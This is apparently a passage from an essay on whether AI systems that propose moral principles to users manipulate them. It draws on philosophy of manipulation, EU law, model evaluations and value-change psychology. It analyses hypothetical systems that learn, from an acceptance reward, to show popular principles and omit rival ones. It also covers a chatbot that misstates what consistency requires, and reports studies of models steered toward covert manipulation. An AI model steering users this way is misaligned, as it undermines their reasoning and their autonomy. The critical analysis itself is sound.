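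One test they report, which Henry Ashton modelled on criminal law, has four conditions: the system had alternatives, it can observe the result, it foresees that its action will bring the result about, and it benefits. The system above meets three of these, since it could have shown C, records each yes, and gets the reward. Whether it meets the foresight condition depends on how it works. If it predicts 80% and 55% before it chooses, it arguably foresees the yes. If training has merely made D more likely to come out, there may be nothing inside it that counts as a prediction, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this is hard to establish for language models.

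### Is showing D manipulation?

Noggle's trickery account and Renzo's account both require someone to be trying to lead the woman astray or to interfere with her reasons. Even a system that passes Ashton's test aims only to get a yes, not to give her a false belief about herself, so it does not manipulate her on these accounts. Some unintentional influence clearly isn't manipulation, such as the way a very tall person may intimidate others.

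Strictly requiring intention causes problems even with human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions small children, who can behave manipulatively before they can form the complex intentions that some theories require. It also describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she considers inattentive. The gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend that, so a theory that requires conscious intention would imply that she is not manipulating them.

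The opposite view is that manipulation requires no state of mind. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, gets close to this view by asking what it is to be manipulated rather than what it is to manipulate. He answers that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago had been a cyborg, whatever is wrong with Othello's beliefs about his wife would still be wrong with them. If Othello had formed the same beliefs because of a bad dream, the story would be tragic, but he would not have been manipulated.

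On this account, the system manipulated the woman into accepting D if it denied her something she had a right to and she accepted D because of that. The dispute is then about what a company owes its users. That may be progress, because companies make promises. If a company claims that its product finds the principle behind a person's judgments, she can reasonably expect the system to choose the principle that best fits hers.

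The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports two compromises. Pepp and colleagues hold that manipulation in the full sense requires intent but that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influence. Either description would suit D, and neither requires attributing a mind to the software, but both leave open whether the usual objections to manipulation still apply. Manipulation may be bad because it shows disrespect, and it is unclear how software could do that. But if it is bad because it damages a person's ability to decide for herself, it makes no difference that the software has no mind.

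### Influence that does not care about reasons

Klenk's own definition of manipulation keeps an aim but drops the wish to mislead. He sets it out in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*. Someone acts manipulatively if, and only if,

- they aim for a person to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and
- they disregard whether the method reveals to the person whatever reasons she has for it.

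The manipulator's attitude, which need not be conscious, is roughly that he would have picked the same method even if it had shown the other person no reasons. Gorin thinks manipulators deliberately fail to track reasons, while Klenk thinks it is enough that they don't care. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, in which the speaker doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar intends to say something false.

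In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk uses an example to show why he thinks the trickery account focuses on the wrong thing. A school cafeteria manager arranges the food so that pupils take more of the healthy dishes. The manager wants them to eat salad, and any poor reasoning that leads them to choose it is an unintended side effect.

This applies to software too if an aim can be a function. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of a "watch next video" suggestion. It counts as manipulative if its function is to keep people watching and not to show them reasons for watching, whatever anyone at the company intended. He also discusses automated A/B testing, in which software compares versions of a web page and installs the most effective one. The site's owner wants only more sales but may unknowingly end up with a page full of tricks. Training on acceptance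 selects principles in the same way. D is shown because people accept it, so it is manipulative on Klenk's account.

To detect indifference, Klenk suggests working out what the system would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons, and comparing that with what it did produce. For the woman, this would presumably be C or a list of all the principles that fit. The system showed D instead, which is a sign of indifference. But the comparison can miss cases. If C had happened to be the more popular sentence, the system would have shown C and passed, even though it would still have been selecting for popularity and not to reveal her reasons. An auditor would therefore need to see the system's selection rule as well as its output.

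Klenk concedes that his criterion may be too broad. All generative AI could count as manipulative under it, and the word would then no longer distinguish legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. The problem seems smaller for systems that propose values, because their developers can choose the selection rule. A system has the function of revealing reasons if it ranks principles by how well they fit the user's judgments and shows her which judgments each principle covers and which it misses.

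### The designer's lack of care

Another option is to judge the software by the conduct of the people who built it, without requiring that they meant to manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an algorithm could be manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent it. Marcia Baron had already loosened the intent requirement for people. She thinks a manipulator needs only "a combination of intent and recklessness", meaning the aim of getting someone to do what one wants and recklessness about how one does it. The manipulator need not be aware of having this aim.

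Baron's description suits a product team that rewards its system whenever a user accepts a proposed principle but never checks which principles users accept. The team wants users to accept what the system proposes and is reckless about the means. A team that regularly compared accepted principles with users' judgments, and corrected the reward when they differed, would be much less reckless. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that talk of a system's intent does not absolve its designers.

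*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) stays closer to the traditional requirement of intention and derives a system's intention from its designer's. A product's stated purpose can be evidence of the designer's intention. The companion app Replika, for instance, advertises "an actual emotional connection" with an AI. The paper acknowledges that deriving intention this way is more complicated when a deep learning system acts autonomously from its designer. The same difficulty arises when a company advertises help with self-knowledge but ends up with a system that maximises how often users say yes, because the stated purpose is innocent.

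Negligence works better as an account of who is to blame than of what happened to the woman. Suppose a careful team takes every reasonable precaution and its system still learns to show D. By the standard of negligence, nobody manipulated her, yet the effect on her is the same as if the team had been reckless. Klenk's criterion avoids this problem because it depends on why D was selected. The two can be used together, so that the selection rule determines whether the influence was manipulative and the team's conduct determines how much to blame them.

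### How law and measurement get by without an answer

The European Union's AI Act avoids part of the dispute, because a regulator who can show that a system distorted people's behaviour does not have to prove that this was the objective. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must come from appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, add that the company need not have intended the harm.

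The word "purposefully" makes intention relevant again, though. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), written before the Act's text was final, connected the word with intent in the thin sense of reasoning or planning towards an objective. This would separate a systematic pattern of manipulation from something a system does by chance. A system that has learned to prefer D would fit the systematic pattern.

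The prohibition has applied since February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on it that month, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice gives the authoritative interpretation.

The question of intent would probably never come up in the woman's case, because the Act bans a technique only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Accepting D instead of C will rarely cause such harm by itself.

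*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating someone's capacity to reason, but none of its measurements depend on whether the model acted deliberately. The researchers count manipulative cues in the model's replies and separately measure whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

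They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on public policy, finance and health. The model was Gemini 3 Pro. Participants first rated their belief about a topic on a scale from 0 to 100 and then learned more about it under one of three conditions:

- With explicit steering, the model had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
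- With non-explicit steering, it had a covert goal but no instruction to use such cues, and was told not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.
- In the control condition, participants turned over information cards and did not talk to the model.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges, and the material favoured one side in every condition, including the cards. Afterwards, participants gave their final view and decided whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to commit money.

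The model produced manipulative cues when prompted to, and it could change both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between topics and countries. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how much people changed, so a developer who makes a model use fewer of them can't assume that its influence has shrunk by the same amount. The measure of change also includes people who were moved by good arguments, so Akbulut and colleagues call it persuasive efficacy.

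These studies provide little evidence about a system that learns from acceptance, because the researchers gave the model its covert goal. Counting cues might also miss D. "Deception is wrong unless it is a kindness to the person deceived. Is this your principle?" contains no threat, guilt or flattery. Klenk argues that the same words can be manipulative in one conversation and harmless in another. "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

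Developers' published rules for their models also forbid manipulation. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases, and permits appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibit a model from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and count concealing relevant facts and selectively omitting viewpoints as ways of steering. Showing D without mentioning C looks like that kind of omission. But a system that has learned to get people to say yes is pursuing a reward its developers chose, and it is unclear whether that counts as an agenda of its own.

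## Choosing one principle among many that fit

Developers could fix the system that learned to prefer D by letting it show only principles that reproduce all of a person's judgments. That would rule out D, but A, B and C would all pass, and the system would still have to choose among them.

### What six judgments leave open

Suppose there are N yes-or-no cases and a person has judged n of them. Each of the remaining N − n cases can go either way, so 2^(N−n) complete sets of verdicts fit her judgments. If she has judged six of 20 cases, 2^14, or 16,384, sets fit. Each further judgment halves that number, but people can always think of another case of deception, so N has no limit.

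Most of these patterns are too haphazard for anyone to put into a sentence. Some of them, however, match principles that people find plausible, and two more cases are enough to show this:

- A doctor hides a grim prognosis from a patient, and the comfort outweighs the harm.
- A man invents a mountain climb to impress a stranger.

The woman has judged six of the eight cases, which leaves four possible patterns of judgment on the other two, and each pattern has a matching principle. The last row adds a new principle, E, under which deception is wrong if it is wrong under either B or C. E also fits all six of her judgments.

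| Principle | Doctor | Mountain climb |
|---|---|---|
| A: more harm than good | All right | All right |
| B: the deceiver's own gain | All right | Wrong |
| C: facts that someone has a claim to | Wrong | All right |
| E: either B or C | Wrong | Wrong |

A allows the climb because the stranger loses nothing by it. B forbids it because the man wants to be admired, but allows the doctor's silence because it is for the patient's sake. C forbids the doctor's silence because the patient may have to decide about treatment or a will, whereas the stranger has nothing to decide.

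The doctor and the climb are separating cases: she has not yet judged them, and rival principles lead to different verdicts on them. Whoever picks A for her therefore decides both cases for her. If a personal assistant later follows A when writing messages in her name, it may tell a sick relative a comforting lie that she would never have told.

Telling these four principles apart takes at least two cases, because a yes-or-no case can only split them into two groups. In general, k principles need at least log₂ k cases, rounded up. Even then, other principles may also fit her judgments. For example, the principle that deception is wrong only if B and C both condemn it gives the same verdicts as A on all eight cases, but a different one on a well-meant lie that does great damage. A rule such as "take the simplest principle" would choose between them, but nothing in her judgments shows that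 her reasons are simple.

### Constitutions that fit equally well

Several principles can also fit real data equally well. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method and warn that someone could pick whichever explanation supports a prejudice about a group of people.

Clifford and colleagues studied the problem with six language models and three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. They divide the work into three roles:

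- The discoverer reads the choices and proposes principles.
- The annotator decides how each principle votes on each pair of answers, if it applies at all.
- The executor turns the principles, or their votes, into one decision per pair.

They describe each principle with two numbers. Coverage is the share of pairs to which the principle applies, and accuracy is the share of those pairs on which its vote matches the person's choice. For the six deceptions, A, B and C each have 100% coverage and 100% accuracy. "It is wrong to lie to a buyer" also has 100% accuracy, but its coverage is one in six, because it applies only to the car with bad brakes.

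Principles can fit past choices well and still predict new ones poorly. In one extreme case, the selected principles had an average accuracy of 88% on the choices the system had learned from, but half of them each applied to no more than about two of the 520 pairs. On new pairs, the average accuracy fell to 59%, when guessing would give 50%.

Different models can also produce different constitutions from the same people's choices. Clifford and colleagues had two models each write a constitution from PRISM, a collection of conversations that often touch on social and ethical questions. One constitution predicted 65.7% of the held-back choices and the other 66.0%, but they favoured different things. The constitution from DeepSeek's model favoured answers that express understanding of the user's concern or deal with relationships, while the one from GPT-4o mini favoured answers that invite the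 user to say more or give practical advice about cash flow. Clifford and colleagues chose this pair because the scores were so close, so it shows that such ties occur but not how often. Both constitutions also get about a third of the choices wrong, and a loose fit leaves room for more alternatives than the perfect fit in the woman's case.

Even when people see the whole list, what they have agreed to also depends on the executor that applies it. Suppose the woman accepts A, B and C together as her constitution. A majority vote allows both the doctor's silence and the invented climb, each by two to one. Another executor that Clifford and colleagues tested follows the most accurate principle that applies. Here all three are equally accurate, so the verdict on the doctor depends on which one comes first. A third executor, a language model that reads the whole list, often disagreed with the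 majority vote in their data.

The annotators are another source of disagreement. Two different models agreed 83% of the time on whether a principle applied to a pair. When both labelled it as applicable, their labels for which answer it favoured differed more often than a single model's repeated labels did. Some of the disagreement is therefore noise within each model, and some comes from models interpreting the same sentence differently.

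### Values and surface features

A rival principle can fit without expressing a moral idea. The woman condemned lies about a car sale, joint savings and a job application, so "Deception is wrong in matters of money" also fits all six of her judgments, as long as a burglary does not count as a matter of money. Few people would call this principle a value, but fit alone gives a system no reason to prefer C.

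*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models explain a user's choices by the user's values or by surface preferences, such as a liking for formal writing. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices made by one user. For example, the user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. These choices can't show whether the user cares about avoiding harm or about formality. The model then has to predict the user's choice in a separating case, where the harm-avoiding agent writes informally and the fair one writes formally.

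Across nine models, predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, and every model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Going from 5 examples to 40 made almost no difference, unsurprisingly, because more choices of the same kind rule out neither explanation. Explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate to 33%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead lowered it to 25%, apparently because the reasoning often focused on the surface features.

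The rate also depended on which value the user preferred. It was 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism, the concern for everyone's welfare. So when the data fit more than one value equally well, the model's own biases influence which one it attributes to the user.

The test is deliberately harsh, because it makes values and surface features coincide perfectly, which they rarely do in reality. It also counts the value as the right answer, though the user might care about formality instead, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable. There is no human score for comparison. People predicted 91% of the user's choices in a check of the material, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 30% figure may no longer hold for current ones. However capable a model is, though, the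 examples alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Leaving out true information

If an interviewer finds A, B and C but shows the woman only A, everything he tells her may still be true. This resembles the gentler form of trickery that Breakey describes, which he calls rational manipulation. In his example, Anna is defending her pro-choice view to Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that she considers true but misleading, and she keeps them from him so that he will not draw the wrong conclusion. Breakey defines rational manipulation by five conditions:

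- Persuasive aim: the persuader wants the listener to accept a thesis.
- Sincerity: the persuader believes that the thesis is true and rationally justified.
- Misleading evidence: the persuader knows something true that the listener might take as important evidence against the thesis.
- Deliberate suppression: the persuader leaves it out for fear that it would mislead the listener.
- Innocent expectations: the listener has no compelling reason to expect this omission.

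In the silent version of the proposal, the interviewer tells the woman that A is the principle behind her judgments and leaves out the evidence that B and C fit them equally well. Three interviewers could send her the same message. One is convinced that A is hers, one picked A because it is easy to program, and one never thought of B or C.

| Condition | Convinced | Wants an easy program | Never thought of B or C |
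|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive aim | Yes | Yes | Only if he argues for A and does not merely ask |
| Sincerity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misleading evidence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deliberate suppression | Yes | No, he only wants a yes | No |
| Innocent expectations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the convinced interviewer meets all five conditions. The six judgments support B and C as much as they support A, so his confidence in A has to come from something else, such as other things she has told him. If he has such evidence, he could show it to her along with B and C.

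Failing a condition does not make an omission acceptable, as Breakey points out. The interviewer who wants an easy program seems to treat her worse than the convinced interviewer does, because he doesn't believe what he wants her to believe. The interviewer who never thought of B or C has a better excuse, because Breakey does not require persuaders to search their minds for evidence against themselves. A company whose software generates B and C and then discards them has less of an excuse, because although the software may have no fear of misleading anyone, the company could easily have kept them.

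Breakey thinks rational manipulation is usually wrong because it disrespects the listener in three ways. She has not consented to it, it replaces her reasoning with the persuader's, and it takes away her control over what to believe and therefore over what to do. He also applies a "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it works only while the other person doesn't understand it. The silent version seems to fail, because if the interviewer said, "Two other principles fit just as well, but I am showing you only this one", the woman would probably ask to see them. Beliefs produced this way are also fragile. The woman may give up A as soon as she comes across B, or a doctor like the one in the example.

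Omitting B can still be manipulative even if she could have thought of it herself, just as a lie is still deceptive even if its victim could have looked up the truth. She has no reason to look for other principles if she thinks the interviewer has told her everything relevant.

But Breakey allows a good deal of selection. Putting the strongest point first is not rational manipulation, so a system may list A above B and C. A persuader who is short of time may leave things out, but this excuse no longer applies in long or repeated conversations, and a chatbot needs only one line to say that other principles fit. Presenting one side can also be acceptable when people expect it, as they do from a salesperson. A clear notice that a system shows one of several fitting principles would create much the same expectation, but a notice put in the fine print to keep people from reading it would still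 count as suppression.

### The argument that something has to be selected

A developer might reply that the system can't show every principle that fits, and that whatever it does show will influence the person. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend nudges this way. A nudge steers people by changing how options appear, without removing any or changing what they cost. A school cafeteria has to arrange its food in some order, and pupils tend to take what catches their eye, so the manager may as well choose the order that is best for them.

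The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones is on a crowded subway train, on his way to a job interview, and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. But he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable does not excuse this bump. Similarly, the fact that any proposal will influence the woman does not excuse an interviewer who uses the proposal to steer her.

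Ivanković and Moles (2025) agree in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view* that the original argument proves too little. A cafeteria's layout will influence pupils whatever the manager does, but nobody has to arrange it for that purpose. Critics of nudging think this difference matters morally because only deliberate design puts people under someone else's control.

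Ivanković and Moles then defend a narrower argument. Carolyn, a cafeteria manager, can predict roughly what customers will take under every available layout, including the current one. She knowingly decides their choices whether she keeps that layout or changes it, so a customer can't fairly complain that she chose with the effects in mind. Bill, a beginner, knows the effect of only one layout. If he tries it out, the customer can fairly complain, because Bill could have refrained.

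A company that has recorded how often users accept A, B and C is in Carolyn's position, so it can't claim that A came out on top by chance. Yet the argument removes only the complaint that someone chose knowingly. It does not justify choosing A, and Ivanković and Moles say that Carolyn still has to answer for which layout she picked. If a woman wanted to know what she values, it would be a poor answer to tell her that A was the easiest to program. Jones likewise has to answer for what his bump did to his rival, even if some bump was unavoidable.

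The cafeteria comparison also fails because pupils can see the rest of the counter, whatever is at eye level, whereas the silent version doesn't show B and C. That omission is why it can count as covert influence. It would not even be a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, because a nudge leaves all the options available. The system has to put one principle first, but it could still show all three or say that six judgments don't settle the matter.

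The system could pick a principle at random. Ivanković and Moles doubt that randomising works in general, since nobody knows what a random park would look like, and a random cafeteria might put a dish in front of the people it harms. A short list of sentences is much easier to randomise. If the system showed A, B or C with equal probability, nobody would be steering the woman towards A, but she would still see one principle and take it for the only one. Showing her the full list in random order makes more sense, because it deals with the influence of order, which the system can't avoid when it presents a list.

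### Showing the rivals and asking further questions

A system could show A, B and C together and also ask for verdicts on the doctor and the climb. The verdicts provide evidence that the list alone does not, because a person may like the sound of A and still feel that the doctor did wrong. Her verdict on the doctor counts against A however well A is worded.

Clifford and colleagues suggest a related check for the data that developers use to train models. If the verdict on a pair of answers changes with the annotator or the executor, the written principles have not settled it, and people should examine the pair more closely. A system that proposes values could similarly look for cases where its candidate principles give different verdicts and ask the user about them.

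The main drawback is the demand on the user's attention. A profile of 20 principles, each with three rivals, would need at least 40 questions if each question helped settle only one principle. Ivanković and Moles describe a school pupil, Jeff, who reads posters about how the cafeteria's layout affects his choices. He takes them seriously for a while, then stops paying attention to them because he has exams and a social life to think about. Nobody can reflect on every choice, and by the 31st question a user may click on whatever ends the session soonest. Those answers would be less useful than six careful ones.

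It therefore makes sense to ask only when the answer will change what the system does. An assistant that writes dating profiles needs the woman's view of the invented climb more than her view of the doctor. It could record that her judgments leave the question about the doctor open.

The wording of the questions can steer her too. "The comfort outweighs the harm" describes the doctor's case in A's terms. C would come to mind more easily if the description added that the patient had asked how long he had left, which could also be true of the same patient.

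Whoever draws up the shortlist has even more influence. The political scientist William Riker studied how politicians win by arranging the situation instead of changing anyone's mind, for instance by redrawing electoral districts. He called this "structuring the world so you can win" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An interviewer who wants the woman to choose A could list it with "Deception is wrong in matters of money" and another principle that fits but that hardly anyone would want. She would pick A even though all three fit, and the interviewer would have told her nothing false.

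A fixed rule would make this harder. The system could merge candidates that mean the same thing, show every one whose fit is within a published margin of the best, and let users write their own. But the rule covers only the candidates the discoverer has proposed. Different models propose different principles from the same data, so using more than one would widen the list, though perhaps not by much. On the separating cases in the Deep Value Benchmark, models from different developers gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 77% for models from the same developer.

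Any shortlist may therefore omit the woman's own principle. Suppose she holds E, and the system offers her A, B and C. If it only asks her to choose one, she may settle for whichever sounds closest. If it instead asks her about the doctor and the climb, she will condemn both, which shows that none of the three is hers.

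## Telling people that a principle follows from their own judgments

Suppose the woman now judges that the doctor was wrong to hide a grim prognosis from his patient. The chatbot has already settled on A, the principle that deception is wrong when it does more harm than good. It tells her that A follows from what she said about the first six deceptions. It adds that A allows what the doctor did, because the comfort outweighed the harm, so to be consistent she should change her mind about him.

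The chatbot is mistaken about what consistency requires. She might give in all the same, because people dislike contradicting themselves.

### What follows from what

A judgment about a case can follow from a principle together with some facts. Under C, deception is wrong when it withholds facts that someone has a claim to for a decision of their own. If the patient had to decide about treatment and had a claim to know how long he had left, it follows from C that the doctor was wrong to hide the prognosis. Anyone who accepts C and these facts but denies that conclusion contradicts themselves.

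Her six judgments don't imply A, because they could all be correct and A still false, for instance if C were the true principle. At most they support A, as observations support a theory that would explain them, and they support B and C just as much. She would not have to accept A even if it were the only candidate that fitted. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that moral judgment doesn't need principles, because a feature that counts against an act in one case may count in favour of it in another. He may be wrong, but if she agrees with him, she can reject every principle on the screen without contradicting any of her judgments.

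A judgment can rule out a principle, though. She cannot consistently accept A, believe that the comfort outweighed the harm, and judge that the doctor was wrong. She has to give up at least one of these, but consistency does not determine which. She could drop A, add an exception for patients, or decide that the doctor was right. She could also dispute the facts, because the patient might have spent his last months differently had he known, in which case the harm may have been greater than the comfort.

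The same holds if she is unsure about all three. At most two of the statements can be true, so the probabilities she gives them should add up to no more than 2:

P(A) + P(comfort outweighed harm) + P(doctor was wrong) ≤ 2

If she is 95% sure about the comfort and 95% sure that the doctor was wrong, she can be at most 10% sure of A. If she is instead 90% sure of A, and still 95% sure about the comfort, she can be at most 15% sure that the doctor was wrong. The inequality applies in the same way to the principle and the verdict, so which one she should doubt depends on her grounds for each. The only grounds the chatbot has given her for A are six cases that B and C also cover.

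She could also leave the conflict unresolved for now. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman distinguished what a set of beliefs implies from what a person should do about it. Someone who notices a contradiction and has no time to work out where the error lies may reasonably live with it for a while.

The chatbot could accurately have said that A would explain her first six verdicts but conflicts with her seventh. That would have given her a reason to doubt A.

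### The wish to be consistent

The handbook chapter *History of Social Psychology* (2010) lists the need to see oneself as consistent, rational and moral among the field's central themes. Psychologists have proposed several ways that people's earlier words and actions influence what they accept later, and some of these don't feel like pressure.

In the late 1960s, Daryl Bem proposed that people often work out their own attitudes by looking at their behaviour, much as an outsider would. He expected this mainly where their inner feelings are weak or ambiguous. Someone who has firm verdicts but can't say what lies behind them is in that position. If a chatbot shows her a list of her verdicts with an interpretation attached, she may infer her principle from what it shows her.

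Sharon Arieli and colleagues used a similar approach in an experiment described in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), a review of 25 attempts to change people's values. Participants went through a checklist of kind acts that most people often perform, such as offering a friend a suggestion, and wrote about such an experience. They also read about the benefits of caring for others and wrote an essay in favour of it. Afterwards, they rated the importance of such values about half a standard deviation higher (d = 0.53). In a further experiment, the effect was still present four weeks later (d = 0.43). The half-hour session combined all these tasks, so it is unclear how much the checklist contributed.

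Commitment can also build up in steps. In a study published in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put up a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. About 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had first been asked to display a small sign about safe driving. Later reviews of this "foot-in-the-door" technique found a much smaller effect on average. A system that collects six easy verdicts and then asks the person to accept a general principle has a similar structure, although agreeing to a sentence is easier than living with a sign.

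In the 1990s, Elliot Aronson, Jeff Stone and others studied what they called induced hypocrisy. Students recorded a talk urging people to use condoms and then recalled times when they had not used them themselves. Afterwards, 83% of them bought condoms, compared with half or fewer in groups that had done only one of these things or had only received information. The students could also have restored consistency by deciding that condoms don't matter much, but that was hard just after saying the opposite on camera. Similarly, whether the woman keeps A or her verdict on the doctor may depend on which of them the conversation has made harder to take back.

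The evidence that people change their attitudes to avoid inconsistency is weaker than its reputation. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues repeated a classic type of experiment in 39 laboratories, with 4,898 participants, some of whom wrote an essay against their own opinion. According to the theory, those who felt free to refuse had no excuse for the contradiction, so they should have changed their opinion more than those who did not feel free. The two groups did not differ significantly, but both moved towards what they had written, compared with people who wrote about something neutral.

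Conversations can shift people's values even without any appeal to consistency. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults wrote advice on other people's dilemmas, some after talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The instructions barred the models from advocating values or recommending a decision. Participants who talked to a model then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than those who read a fixed AI-written text, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. An experimenter who wanted to measure the added effect of saying "this follows from what you said" would therefore have to compare it with an ordinary conversation and test people again later.

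### Rokeach's experiments

The closest precedent for such a test is the work of Milton Rokeach, a social psychologist who began studying value change at Michigan State University in 1966. In a 1971 paper, he described his method, which he called self-confrontation, as making people aware of inconsistencies that already existed in their values and attitudes.

*Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974), a doctoral thesis from Rokeach's research group, describes the main experiment. Students ranked 18 values by how important each was to them, then guessed how the average Michigan State student would rank them. Next, they saw the actual order for 298 students, which had freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter said this suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's.

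The students then stated how they felt about the civil rights movement and saw a second table. In it, everyone tended to rank freedom high, but opponents of civil rights ranked equality very low, while activists ranked it even above freedom. The experimenter said that the opponents were perhaps indifferent to other people's freedom. Finally, the students compared their own rankings with both tables and marked whether they were satisfied with where they had put each of the 18 values. A control group only ranked the values.

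Rokeach tested both groups again after three weeks, three to five months and 15 to 17 months. He reported that the first group generally ranked freedom and equality higher than before, while the control group showed no similar change. At the two later tests, the first group's racial attitudes had also become more favourable to equality than the control group's. As late as 21 months after the single session, he also reported, members of the first group were more likely to take steps such as joining the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

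In *Long-Term Value Change Initiated by Computer Feedback* (1975), Rokeach reported that feedback from a computer could also start a lasting change in people's values. So the idea that a machine can change people's values by commenting on them is about fifty years old.

### What moved the students

Rokeach thought that the students saw themselves as fair and democratic, became dissatisfied with themselves when they realised that their rankings did not match this, and changed their values to fit their self-image. He assumed they had this self-image but did not measure it. The inconsistency was also less clear than the experimenter made it sound. The students had to rank all 18 values, so a student could care about other people's freedom and still put equality eleventh because ten other values mattered even more to her.

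McLellan tested which parts of the procedure were necessary. He assigned 300 white students at random to five groups and asked them to rank the values again four weeks later. The table shows the average ranks at that point, adjusted for the groups' initial rankings. A lower number means greater importance.

| Information in the session | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Own ranking, other students' rankings, experimenter's interpretation | 7.55 | 4.87 |
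| Other students' rankings, experimenter's interpretation | 8.60 | 4.33 |
| Own ranking, other students' rankings, no interpretation | 9.17 | 5.52 |
| Own ranking, experimenter's interpretation | 9.14 | 5.95 |
| Control | 9.42 | 5.75 |

The full procedure raised both values significantly above the control group's. The version without the student's own ranking still raised freedom, but its effect on equality was only marginal. The other two versions had no significant effect.

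The condition in the fourth row most resembles a chatbot saying "this follows from what you said". The experimenter told these students what their own rankings implied but showed them no data about others, and their values hardly changed. Self-consistency pressure alone may therefore be weaker than Rokeach's results suggest. McLellan attributes this to people distrusting labels as vague as "equality" until they see their peers using them in a way they recognise. People might distrust a principle written in full sentences less, so the result may not apply to systems that propose values.

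Students may also have ranked freedom higher to match other students. The experimenter had told them that students already valued their own freedom highly, which seems a poor reason to raise it further, but the table's layout may explain why they did. It listed the values in order of average rank, which put freedom second in McLellan's study, even though the control group's average rank for freedom was 5.75. A student who had put freedom fifth, close to the average, would have seen "second" and concluded that everyone else valued it more.

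Fear of being judged is another possible explanation. *Evaluation apprehension as a factor in the Rokeach Value Change Paradigm*, a master's thesis from Memorial University of Newfoundland, used written messages that hinted at moving the value "a world of beauty" up or down in people's rankings. The messages also varied in how strongly they made people feel evaluated. When people felt strongly evaluated, those who received an upward hint ranked the value higher than the others did, even six weeks later. When the message played down evaluation, the hints made no significant difference. But an earlier study by Rokeach and Raymond Cochrane found as much change in anonymous classroom sessions as in face-to-face ones, where people should worry more about what the experimenter thinks. Anonymity may not have removed the worry, since the experimenter told students which ranking looked selfish.

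Other studies suggest limits to the method. *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change* (Grube, 1976) studied students who had all ranked equality between 13th and 18th. After the procedure, equality rose among students whose low ranking of it was thought to clash with their self-image, but did not rise significantly among the rest. McLellan also describes how a researcher named Waddell tried to make Black students more militant by suggesting that "a world at peace" conflicted with Black solidarity. Their rankings changed at once, but the effect was gone three weeks later.

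The US Army had even less success. Pleban, Dyer and colleagues (1983), in *Self-Confrontation as a Means of Changing the Values and Behavior*, picked out 178 new infantry officers who gave a low rating to physical fitness, national security or a sense of accomplishment. About half, chosen at random, were told by letter that their peers and successful senior officers rated the value higher. By the end of the 14-week course, their ratings had risen by about one point on a seven-point scale, but so had the ratings of officers who got no letter. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people answer again, and without a control group the Army might have concluded that the letters worked. Officers who received the letter about accomplishment did better on two of the five measures of behaviour, but this is weak evidence because three values and five measures made 15 comparisons.

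A newer study described by Russo and colleagues suggests that an experimenter can choose the direction of change, at least for a short time. Greg Maio and colleagues showed participants made-up rankings, supposedly from their peers, with one of four groups of values at the top. Participants read a short essay praising those values and wrote about why their peers might hold them. Afterward, they tended to care more about those values and less about the opposite ones. This doesn't refute Grube, because most people care about all four groups of values to some extent, whereas the people in his second group had no apparent reason to want to rank equality higher.

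### Was self-confrontation manipulative?

McLellan denied that the experimenter persuaded anyone, and described the experimenter as providing a "catalytic surface" on which people discovered their own inconsistency. The tables contained real data, and the students could disagree with what the experimenter said about them. Grube's and Waddell's results also suggest that the procedure could not give people just any value for long. If someone does think of herself as fair, pointing out a choice of hers that seems unfair may help her live by her own standards.

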